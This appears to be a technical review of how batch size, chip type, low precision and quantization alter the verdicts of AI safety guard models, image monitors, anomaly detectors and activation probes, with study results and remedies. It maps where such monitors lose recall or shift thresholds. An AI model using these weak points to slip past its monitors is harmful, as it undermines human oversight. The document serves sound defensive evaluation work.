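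A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more than other answers. The share of safety answers that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% depending on the model. The type of safety training did not predict this rate, but the rate had a correlation of 0.91 with how often a model's wording changed at all when the batch changed. More of the safety changes were towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81). In a study of mixed batches, by contrast, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers, but that study found no overall effect and could have missed any effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Batching therefore does not shift answers in a consistent direction that an operator could correct for.

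In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by taking 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study and running each one twice on the same H100, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant ones. Of the 55 labels, 22 changed with the standard kernels and none with the batch-invariant kernels, which also left the wording of every answer unchanged. Since the prompts, models and hardware were the same, the standard kernels must have caused the 22 changes.

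Kadadekar's figure of 22 in 55, or 40%, comes from prompts chosen because they had already flipped in a study with 31,410 scored answers. Such a sample can show whether batching changes refusals, but not how often it does so on ordinary prompts. For those, the estimate of 0.16% is the better guide. The result is also limited to one version of vLLM, one type of chip and three small models.

### From one chip to another

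Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (A100 and L40S), two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The models always emitted their highest-scoring token. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in bf16, 5.74 in fp16 and zero in fp32. With only 30 problems, a single changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bf16 was only about 1 point, but more than 90% of the responses diverged at some point in their wording, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

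Reasoning models varied most because they write thousands of tokens, and the top candidates for any of those tokens can be nearly tied. A guard model that reasons for hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers is therefore likely to be more sensitive to a change of hardware than one that gives its verdict in its first token.

Two cards of the same model produce the same results if the software, batch size and number of linked processors also match. Cankaya got identical bits from A100 cards at two different cloud companies under these conditions. Cards of different generations usually produce different results, partly because their matrix units group the products differently and partly because the software uses different kernels on them.

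Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared an A100, an L40S and an H100, which belong to three NVIDIA designs called Ampere, Ada and Hopper. They multiplied matrices of seven different shapes in fp32 with NVIDIA's standard library. No shape gave the same bits on all three chips:

| Pair of chips | Shapes with identical results |
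|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 0 of 7 |
| A100 and H100 | 3 of 7 |
| L40S and H100 | 2 of 7 |

The few matches occurred where the library happened to select the same kernel, so an operator cannot rely on them. The differences were at most about 5 millionths of the size of the output. They were far larger in bf16. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least one pair of chips on 31% to 100% of problems.

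Cooper and colleagues also examined why so many answers changed. At about 1% of positions, the two highest-scoring tokens were less than 0.1 apart. Moving to another chip typically changed that gap by 0.063 in bf16, which is enough to reverse the order of many of these pairs. In fp32 it changed the gap by about 0.00002 to 0.00004. The number of flips is roughly proportional to the size of the error, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many, but extra precision doesn't rule them out unless the results are identical.

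A new software version can have the same effect as a new chip. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, changed a model's internal activations by 1 to 5%, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. An activation probe reads a model's activations, so a routine update could alter its input.

There is less evidence comparing chips from different manufacturers. Cankaya's experiments cover only NVIDIA chips, and Cooper and colleagues describe exact agreement across manufacturers as an open problem because both the hardware and the software differ.

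Integer arithmetic removes one cause of these differences, which is that floating-point sums can depend on the order of addition. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size, so rounding can erase a small number when the machine adds it to a large one. Integers are always 1 apart, so their sums need no rounding and are the same in any order.

Kasa and colleagues found that moving a text to a different place in the batch changed its raw scores by about 0.00001 on a graphics processor, but left every bit the same on an ordinary processor using 8-bit integers. They also ran integer models on two Android phones (Android phones almost always have ARM chips). When the scales were fixed in advance, the phone results no longer depended on the other texts in the batch. But an 8-bit model may still do some steps in floating point, such as rescaling between layers, and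 the results of those steps can differ from chip to chip. The tests therefore do not show that phones from two manufacturers would compute the same score.

### A mixed-precision fault in production

Users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs in a service that ran on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

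One of the bugs came from mixed precision on Google's TPU chips. The models computed the probability of each possible next token in bf16, but to save time the compiler had converted some operations to fp32, which part of the chip uses natively. Steps that should have identified the same most probable token were therefore comparing numbers at different precisions. Sometimes their results differed, and the most probable token disappeared from the list of candidates.

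Anthropic first saw this in December 2024 and worked around it. On 26 August 2025, its engineers deployed code to fix the precision problem, which exposed a separate fault in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. They withdrew the change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September, and switched to an exact method with higher precision. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September.

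The complaints were about the quality of answers, so the case does not show how many refusals or safety verdicts changed. It does show a kind of failure that the margin cannot prevent. Ordinary rounding noise flips only close decisions, but if the software drops the most probable token, the verdict becomes "safe" even when a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 99%.

### Remedies and their cost

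A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to do this is to use one kernel for all shapes, even where another would be faster. Attention is harder because the number of terms in its sums grows with the length of the text. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the server's load changes. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

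This makes results repeatable on one type of chip. To make different chips agree, Yuan and colleagues recommend computing in fp32. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory and expands them to fp32 just before each multiplication. The differences between chips become very small but don't disappear. Cooper and colleagues also fix the order of addition. Their kernels, called ReproFuse, avoid the matrix units because the internal rounding of those units differs between generations. They use only basic operations that follow the IEEE standard exactly.

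| Remedy | Effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines | Identical results at any batch size on one type of chip | Matrix multiplication about 20% slower; 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests |
| Batch-invariant matrix kernels, Kasa and colleagues | Identical results for small classifiers | Almost none for single texts; 1.3 to 1.5 times the delay for large batches |
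| fp32 throughout, Yuan and colleagues | Almost identical text across chips and batches | Twice the memory and time of bf16 |
| LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues | Fewer than 3.4% of responses diverge | 34% less memory than fp32 |
| ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues | Identical linear layers on A100, L40S and H100 | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |

ReproFuse's speed is measured relative to LayerCast, which is slow. ReproFuse does not use the matrix units, so it may still be slower than ordinary bf16. It also leaves the attention code unchanged. All three chips produced identical text in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the other combination, the output for one problem differed because of a tiny difference in attention on the H100.

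The slowdown from batch invariance may be shrinking. The 42 seconds in the table come from code that Thinking Machines had not fully optimised, and Cankaya cites a 2026 report in which DeepSeek describes batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models that add very little overhead.

Switching to batch-invariant kernels changes the scores once, because the new kernels add numbers in a different order. An operator who set a threshold with the old kernels should therefore check it again. The new kernels make verdicts repeatable but not more accurate, so a harmful request that scores just below the threshold will now pass every time.

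Limiting the extra computation to close cases reduces the total needed. Kasa and colleagues reran the inputs on which reduced-precision models had the smallest margins, using fixed reference conditions. Rerunning 22% of the inputs caught all 44 flips in a held-out dataset. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that passing on the least confident 17 to 18% of decisions raised agreement with the original model to 99.5 to 99.7%. On their own company's data, the share passed on was 26 to 30%.

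An operator who only needs to reconstruct a disputed verdict can keep the fast kernels and record the conditions. According to Cankaya, the record must include the type of graphics card, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is split across cards, and the batch size at every step. If a server reads some prompts while it is writing answers to others, the record must also include the length of each text. With these details, an auditor can repeat the calculation on the same type of card and get the same bits. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA cards on an ordinary processor. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it exactly reproduced the results of the layers tested, so an auditor may not need the original type of card.

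## Do safety classifiers keep their accuracy and thresholds at low precision and on edge devices?

Most published conversions of safety classifiers to 8 or 4 bits reduce accuracy by a point or two. A few reduce it by 6 to 20 points, and the loss on one kind of input can be much larger than the average.

It is harder to find out what happens at the threshold. Many studies report only AUROC, which leaves the threshold out, or F1, which merges missed cases and false alarms into one number:

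F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 depends on the threshold, but a guard that misses more harmful cases can have the same F1 as one that raises more false alarms.

### A guard model for a phone

Guard models are large for a phone. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives their usual size as 1 to 9 billion parameters and notes that they take seconds to reach a verdict on an ordinary processor. In 2024, Meta compressed its one-billion-parameter guard from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes and ran it on a Motorola phone. According to *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Meta's researchers made five changes:

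1. They removed 4 of the 16 layers, choosing those that changed their input least, and dropped the least active neurons from the rest. This brought the model down to 2.1 gigabytes.
2. They used quantization-aware training to round most of the weights to 4 bits and the activations to 8 bits, which left 0.9 gigabytes.
3. They rounded the table that turns tokens into vectors to 4 bits without any retraining, which left 0.5 gigabytes.
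4. They kept only 20 of the model's 128,000 possible output tokens, since a verdict needs little more than "safe", "unsafe" and a category number.
5. They trained the small model to imitate the output probabilities of Llama Guard 3-8B, a guard with 8 billion parameters. This technique is called distillation.

Each token's activations get their own scale, based only on that token's values. Other requests in a batch therefore can't change the scale, unlike in the per-batch schemes that Kasa and colleagues tested.

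Meta compared the compressed model with the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B on an internal test set in nine languages. Both models give their verdict by generating a word, so the comparison covers the default decision rule, not an adjustable threshold.

| Language | F1, original | F1, compressed | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
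| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

In English, the compressed model had a slightly better F1 and false-positive rate. Outside English, its false-positive rate never fell, and it rose in six of the eight languages. Meta's researchers write that both measures were better in English and five other languages, but their own results show a better false-positive rate only in English.

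In Vietnamese, the compressed model's F1 rose slightly even though false alarms rose by about a third, which is possible only if the model also caught more of the harmful cases. It flagged more harmful and harmless inputs alike, as a guard with a lower threshold would. An operator who looked only at F1 would miss the increase in refusals for harmless users.

The abstract of *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* describes the compressed model's scores as "comparable or superior" to the original's. That is fair for the English results, but they are only weak evidence about quantization, because Meta also pruned and distilled the model. Distillation improved F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning on Meta's internal data. The compressed model leads by only 0.5 points in English, so it might well have trailed without the larger teacher. The paper does not compare the same pruned and distilled network in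 bf16 and in 4 bits, which would isolate the effect of quantization.

### Llama Guard 4 at 8 and 4 bits

Red Hat has published a cleaner comparison, in which it quantized Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 without pruning or retraining it. The 4-bit version uses GPTQ with a separate scale for each group of 128 weights and leaves the activations at 16 bits. The 8-bit version quantizes the activations as well as the weights.

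Red Hat ran all three versions on 39 public test sets. Average F1 was 0.671 for the original, 0.669 at 8 bits and 0.665 at 4 bits. Recall fell slightly more, and the change varied a lot between test sets:

| Test set | Recall, original | Recall, 8-bit | Recall, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 39 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.563 |
| DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.370 |
| HarmfulQA | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
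| I-Physical-Safety | 0.340 | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| I-Controversial | 0.425 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

Red Hat (2025) states that the quantized models in its collection keep more than 99% of their original accuracy. The 4-bit guard keeps 99.1% of the original's average F1, which meets that standard, but only 98.5% of its average recall, which does not. On the stereotypes test, it keeps only 88% of the original recall. These ratios don't show that the guard already missed many harmful cases before quantization. Averaged over the test sets, the original misses 43% of them and the 4-bit version misses 44%.

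At 4 bits, recall fell on 28 test sets, rose on 8 and stayed the same on 3, which does not look like random noise. If the sets were independent and each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 800 tries.

Neither model card gives a false-positive rate. But precision follows from the two numbers they do give:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

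XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On this set, the formula gives a precision of 0.90 for the original and 0.91 for the 4-bit version, while recall fell from 0.780 to 0.765. Recall also fell slightly and precision rose slightly on OpenAI's moderation data and on Toxic Chat, a set of real user prompts. The 4-bit guard therefore flagged fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, which is consistent with a small shift of its scores towards "safe". An operator could correct such a shift by resetting the threshold, but would need to read the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" rather than rely on the word it generates.

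### A newer guard in three 4-bit formats

Istanbul's water and sewerage authority, İSKİ, wanted a guard model that could share a graphics card with its main language model. İSKİ's *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B* is a 4-bit version of a guard from the developers of the Qwen models, which can follow a response token by token and label it safe, controversial or unsafe. İSKİ tried AWQ and two 4-bit formats that need no sample data, nf4 and fp4. The fp4 weights take up 2.67 gigabytes, compared with 8.05 in bf16.

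On 200 responses from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, the fp4 version had a recall of 78.6%, and the bf16 and AWQ versions had 77.0%. These percentages work out to 99 and 97 of the 126 harmful responses. Each version raised 10 false alarms on the 74 harmless responses. This is close to the comparison an operator needs, since recall and false alarms are measured under the same decision rule, but a difference of two responses is too small to rank the formats. İSKİ concludes only that fp4 causes no measurable degradation.

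İSKİ also wrote 24 test scenarios in English and Turkish. Only one important verdict changed under nf4: all three nf4 configurations downgraded a Turkish jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) from "unsafe" to "controversial". Whether this counts as a miss depends on how the operator handles "controversial" responses.

The guard can also run with a threshold, by adding the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial" and flagging a response when the sum is high enough. İSKİ measured this for the fp4 version on 1,000 responses:

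| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the top label is "unsafe" | 79.7% | 10.3% |
| Flag if the sum is at least 0.40 | 84.8% | about 16% |
| Flag if the sum is at least 0.30 | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| Flag if the sum is at least 0.20 | 87.9% | about 23% |

The choice of rule matters far more here than the difference between fp4 and bf16. But İSKİ has no such figures for bf16, so an operator who had chosen a threshold of 0.30 for the original model could not tell from İSKİ's figures how the conversion would change its false alarms.

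All these tests score each response once, at the end. A streaming guard like HaloGuard can stop a response at any token, but İSKİ did not separately test how often the quantized guard would stop one early.

### Saturation in 8-bit image classifiers

Monitors that process camera images often run on small boards with a dedicated chip that is fastest with 8-bit integers. Integer activations need a fixed range, and a badly chosen range can cause much larger errors than rounding.

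Raju (2026), in *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines*, converted a 34-layer image classifier to 8 bits for the deep learning accelerator on an NVIDIA Jetson board. The classifier checks a person in an image for two attributes, which Raju does not name because the work belongs to a private research programme. Every version used a threshold of 0.5, so the accuracies in this table show the effect of converting a classifier without adjusting its threshold. The test set had about 2,000 images.

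| Version | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | AUROC for the two attributes |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 94.5% | 0.986 and 0.983 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 95.0% | 0.984 and 0.978 |
| 8-bit, ranges set by hand | 94.0% | 0.975 and 0.973 |
| 8-bit, automatic "entropy" calibration | 75.0% | 0.836 and 0.859 |

The automatic method uses sample activations to select the range that keeps the distribution of rounded values closest to the original. Most activations are small, so it selected a narrow range with fine steps. The clip in the quantization formula then set any activation above that range to 127, the largest signed 8-bit value, an effect called saturation.

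Suppose the automatic method sets the top of the range at 2. Activations of 2, 3 and 6 all become 127 and read back as 2, so the next layer receives the same value for all three. With a range of −8 to 8, which Raju set by hand for the inner layers, the same activations become 32, 48 and 95, and read back as 2.02, 3.02 and 5.98. The steps are four times as coarse, but the large activations are no longer clipped. In the automatic version, each layer worked on inputs that earlier layers had already clipped, and the error accumulated through the network.

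Raju's network caps its activations at 6, which made it easier to choose ranges by hand. An earlier version without that cap had a wider spread of activations, and automatic calibration reduced its accuracy to 69% for one attribute and 66% for the other.

The automatic version's AUROC fell from about 0.98 to about 0.85, so its scores no longer separated the two groups well at any threshold, and resetting the threshold could not have fully fixed this. With quantization-aware training, the curves of recall against false-positive rate were almost identical to those of the fp32 network. The half-point gain in accuracy is not evidence that 8 bits are better, because it amounts to about ten images per attribute and the network had 25 more rounds of training.

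Retraining also made the choice of calibration much less important. When Raju set the ranges with entropy calibration before quantization-aware training, accuracy was 94.5%. That version had a slightly higher AUROC than the one with 95.0% accuracy, so the choice between them depends on which measure a developer uses.

Raju's hand-set ranges limit the final score to between −1 and 1 before it is converted to a probability. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, so if the chip clips the score as specified, the classifier's output can never exceed 0.73. This does not affect verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but with the same setting, a monitor using HaloGuard's threshold of 0.975 would never raise an alarm. The clipping may also explain part of the drop in AUROC, since the most confident cases would all get the same score.

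### When accuracy falls by more

Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, got worse results with mammograms. They trained four kinds of network to label a growth malignant or benign, then converted them to 8 bits, using 500 sample images to set the ranges. The networks are diagnostic tools, but they make the same kind of two-way decision as a runtime monitor. Each network picks the more probable label, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5. The figures are averages over three training runs.

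| Network | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% to 66.5% | 0.669 to 0.630 | 0.800 to 0.751 | 10.7% |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4% to 70.3% | 0.657 to 0.622 | 0.784 to 0.768 | 4.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% to 68.5% | 0.651 to 0.515 | 0.784 to 0.721 | 18.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% to 65.3% | 0.613 to 0.237 | 0.772 to 0.732 | 9.9% |

The last column shows how often the two versions of a network gave very different probabilities for the same image, which Kotla and Gomez defined as a cosine similarity below 0.8 (identical probabilities have a similarity of 1). With two labels, the similarity can be that low without a flip only if one version's probability for a label is close to 50% and the other's is above 87%, so nearly all these cases are flips.

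Quantizing Wide ResNet-50 to 8 bits lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point, but at least one in six of its predictions changed or came close to changing. In those cases, the fp32 version was right 52% of the time and the 8-bit version 45%, so the errors that quantization added and removed almost cancelled out. This was not true of ResNet-50, whose fp32 version was right 70% of the time when the two versions strongly disagreed, compared with 31% for the 8-bit version.

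Unlike the other three networks, ViT-B/16, the only transformer, had an F1 that collapsed after conversion while its AUROC fell by only 0.04. Its scores kept most of their ranking, so they had probably shifted relative to the threshold, and the network missed most of the malignant growths. Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating this network and Wide ResNet-50 after conversion.

The damage to ViT-B/16 also depended heavily on the training run. Of its 114 large changes, 94 came from one run, 16 from another and 4 from the third. All three runs used the same design, training data and conversion method. A developer who retrains a monitor therefore can't rely on the previous version's quantization test.

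Raju's classifier may have done so much better because its best version had quantization-aware training and its task was easier, with an fp32 accuracy of 94.5% compared with about 72%. A network that is wrong more than a quarter of the time probably has many cases near its threshold. Quantization-aware training is not the whole explanation, because Raju's classifier reached 94.0% with only sensible ranges.

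### Compressed out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector can be a separate network that has to share a small computer with the system it protects. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) uses a Jetson Nano on a miniature self-driving car. One detector had to identify lighting brighter than anything in its training data, and another had to identify rain and snow.

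Both detectors use an encoder that condenses an image into a few numbers. Training makes those numbers follow a bell curve for familiar images, and the detector's score is based on how far they depart from it. Moving the lighting detector from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers cut its size from 67 megabytes to about 18. With quantization-aware training, its AUROC was slightly higher than the original's 0.852. But when Bansal and colleagues also removed layers from the rain and snow detector, its AUROC fell much faster in 8-bit integers than in 16-bit floating point. Their final design, which combines several kinds of compression, ran 28% faster on the processor and 20% faster on the graphics chip, and kept AUROC within 5% of the original.

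AUROC is a particularly risky measure for these detectors. It depends only on how the scores rank images, and Bansal and colleagues found that compression raised the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images by similar amounts, which preserved the ranking. But the rain and snow detector compares its score with a set threshold, so the same rise could make ordinary images trigger false alarms. They report a recall of 95.5% and a false-positive rate of 25% for the original lighting detector, but only AUROC for the compressed versions, so their results don't show whether compression caused more false alarms.

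In *Extracting Usable Predictions from Quantized Networks through Uncertainty Quantification for OOD Detection*, Singhal and Srinivasan (2024) filtered out an 8-bit image classifier's uncertain predictions. They ran the classifier up to 50 times on each image with random parts switched off, and discarded images whose results did not clearly pass a threshold. With one network, this removed 23 of 100 test images, 15 of which the network would have misclassified. The method seems useful, but they did not run it on the full-precision network, so the experiment doesn't show whether quantization changed which images were discarded. Quantization alone lowered F1 by one point in one network and two in the other, a difference of one or two answers on 100 images.

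### Detectors that store examples

Some detectors store normal examples instead of a description learned by a network. To inspect a product, the detector cuts a photograph of it into small patches, describes each patch by 1,024 numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest stored description. The image's score depends largely on the patch farthest from any stored description. These descriptions can take up a lot of memory, so operators may want to compress them.

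Chen and Yu (2026), in *A Calibration-Referenced Protocol for Measuring Decision Stability under Reference Bank Compression*, compared two ways of rounding the store. The simpler one turns each number into an 8-bit integer. The other, product quantization, splits each description into pieces and stores only the position of each piece's closest match in a short list of typical pieces. Unlike Raju, they set a new threshold for each compressed version, using 32 images, so the flips they measured reflect both the new threshold and the new scores.

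Rounding to 8 bits shrinks the store to a quarter of its size. At that size, the detector could keep nearly all its examples, and at most 0.05% of verdicts changed. To reach a tenth of the original size, the 8-bit version also had to discard examples. On VisA, a set of product photographs, it then changed 0.46% of verdicts at a threshold aimed at 1% false alarms, although its AUROC was very slightly higher than the full detector's. Product quantization could keep every example at a tenth of the original size and changed 0.30% of verdicts. On MVTec AD, a second set, the 8-bit version changed 2.6% of verdicts and product quantization changed 1.4%.

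To judge whether such numbers matter, Chen and Yu left the store uncompressed and set the threshold 200 times with different groups of 32 calibration images. This alone changed some verdicts, because the threshold for 1% false alarms is the highest of the 32 scores and so depends on which images are in the group. In 35 of 36 test conditions on VisA and 34 of 39 on MVTec AD, compressing the store to a tenth of its original size with product quantization changed no more verdicts than a typical change of calibration images. An operator with so few calibration images would gain more from collecting more of them than from a larger store.

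Much stronger compression did harm the detector, but the harm barely showed on normal images. With product quantization at 1% of the original size, only 1.3% of verdicts changed on a separate set of normal VisA images, compared with 28% among the fifth of defective products whose scores were closest to the threshold. In one test on metal nuts, using a store size that Chen and Yu's procedure had picked automatically, no verdicts changed on the separate normal images, but 71 of 109 changed on the test images. Normal images are usually easier to collect than images of defects, so an operator might well check a compressed detector only on normal images and miss the problem.

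### Sharing the work between processors

Running a guard on the device protects privacy and saves network traffic. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a compact guardrail for AI agents that operate a phone's apps. It runs on the phone and checks each action before the agent carries it out, so screenshots of messages or payments don't have to leave the device. In a test with 110 tasks, the guard reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised the number of tasks the agent completed from 48 to 58. The test compared an agent with and without a guard, so it shows that a small guard can be useful but doesn't measure how much low precision degrades a guard's performance.

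Meta's researchers ran Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 on a phone's CPU alone, although Meta's software for phones can also use neural processors, the chips for running neural networks that many phones have. The model took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and generated at least 30 tokens per second. The initial wait is noticeable if the user can't see a response until the guard has checked it.

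In Raju's Jetson system, the graphics chip finds people in the current video frame while the accelerator classifies those from the previous frame, so every classification arrives one frame late. At full resolution, the system handled 12.5 frames per second, compared with 10.5 when the graphics chip did both jobs and 13.3 when the system only looked for people.

In this arrangement, a mistake in the number format can delay a verdict as well as change it. The accelerator needs an 8-bit scale for every step of the network. When Raju left out the scales for one type of step, the compiler could run those steps in fp16 instead. Classifying a batch then took 127 milliseconds instead of 20, longer than the roughly 76 milliseconds between frames. A monitor with this fault would keep falling further behind the camera, or have to skip frames, even if all its verdicts were correct.

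A guardrail can also send only the difficult cases to the neural processor. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested this design on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a chip for data centres, not phones. A simple text classifier on the ordinary processor settles a prompt if at least 70% confident. Otherwise it passes the prompt to a 322-million-parameter network, which runs in fp16 on the neural processor. Chen chose the 70% cut-off on separate validation data. In a live test, the simple classifier settled 123 of 130 prompts, and the whole system made one mistake and raised no false alarms.

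The split made the system slower, averaging 42 milliseconds per prompt compared with 22 when the larger network handled every prompt by itself. Most of that time went to the simple classifier, which took about 39 milliseconds to prepare and compare the text. The split did reduce the neural processor's work, which matters more on a device where other programs need that chip.

Precision can also matter at the 70% cut-off, where a small error in the simple classifier's confidence can change which model judges a prompt. The verdict then changes only if the two models disagree. Chen tested only one number format on each processor, and the live test sent only seven prompts to the larger network, which would have been too few to measure this effect.

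## Do probes that read a model's activations survive quantization?

A frozen probe is one whose weights and threshold stay fixed after training. If an operator then quantizes the language model, the activations the probe reads change slightly, and its classifications may change too.

In tests on small open models, quantization rarely made a frozen probe much worse at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones, but fine-tuning often did. None of these tests includes results for the probe's original threshold on a quantized model, although that threshold determines which cases the probe flags.

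### How a change in the activations moves the score

The simplest probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. The dot product w · x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If quantization changes the activations by d, the new score is

w · (x + d) + b = (w · x + b) + w · d

so the score moves by w · d. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = −2.1, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. The activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 2.1 = 0.4, which triggers the alarm. If d = (−0.2, 0.1), then w · d = −0.5, the score falls to −0.1 and the alarm disappears. If d = (0.1, 0.2), then w · d = 0 and the score doesn't move, even though this change is exactly as large.

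Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, so a change in a random direction is usually nearly at right angles to w. With 4,096 entries, typically only about 1/64 of the change's length (1/√4,096) lies along w. This is one reason to expect probes to tolerate rounding. However, rounding errors are not spread evenly over all directions. In Khatri's experiments, they tended to be largest along the directions in which the activations varied most, so they are not necessarily close to right angles to w.

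If d is the same for every input, it shifts all the scores equally, which a new threshold can correct, but if d varies between inputs, it adds noise.

### Quantization compared with fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Separate probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Each probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Duan trained probes at six depths in each model and repeated the training five times at each depth, using different samples of the data.

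Duan then ran the frozen probes on updated versions of the models. Five of the 12 updates were quantizations and seven were fine-tunings. Duan tested 2,520 of the full design's 2,880 combinations of model, monitor, update, depth and training sample. The other 360 were left out because Gemma had no public versions in three of the quantized formats.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
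|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused a large drop in 16 of 840 combinations (1.9%) and never pushed a probe below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable.

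LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additional matrices, called an adapter. Operators can keep the adapter separate or add it to the original weights. Both gave almost identical results, so the damage comes from what the model learned rather than from how the server applies the adapter.

Duan attributes the contrast to what each kind of update is designed to do. Quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, which seems to leave its activations mostly in place. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, and can move the pattern that a probe reads. A new probe can usually still find the pattern. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance across 42 combinations. The frozen probes had failed because w no longer pointed in the right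 direction.

Some monitors degraded much more often than others. Across all 12 updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of combinations and probes for harmful requests in 36%, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. Personal information may be a weaker signal in the activations, and two of the seven fine-tunings trained the models specifically on removing personal information.

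### Does a quantized base make fine-tuning worse?

QLoRA trains an adapter on top of an already quantized model, in this case one quantized to NF4. It damaged probes the most in Duan's test, although NF4 alone did very little damage. Duan argues that quantization does little harm to a probe until the adapter starts to move the model's activations. This explains why QLoRA did more damage than NF4 alone, but not why it did more than ordinary LoRA, which also moves the activations.

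Part of that second gap may come from differences in training data. Duan's QLoRA adapter learned only safety behaviour, while the LoRA figures average over adapters for safety, privacy and general instructions.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares LoRA and QLoRA more closely, using each to fine-tune two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests with two amounts of training data. Frozen probes lost more AUROC with QLoRA in two of the four comparisons and more with LoRA in the other two. Operators should expect frozen probes to lose AUROC after either kind of fine-tuning, but there is little evidence that a quantized base model increases the loss.

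### Repairing a probe without labels

If an update has only moved the activations, an operator can try to move them back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and used the paired activations to fit a map A that turns each new activation x into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then reads A · x instead of x. The operator needs access to both versions of the model but doesn't have to label any prompts as harmful or harmless.

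In a test of 216 combinations, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but most results were better than it required. The personal-information probes scored 0.855 before the update and between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. As a check, Duan tried random maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs, and both made the probes much worse.

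The models in this test appear to have been updated by fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show how well realignment repairs the few probes that quantization damages. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the old threshold works again after realignment.

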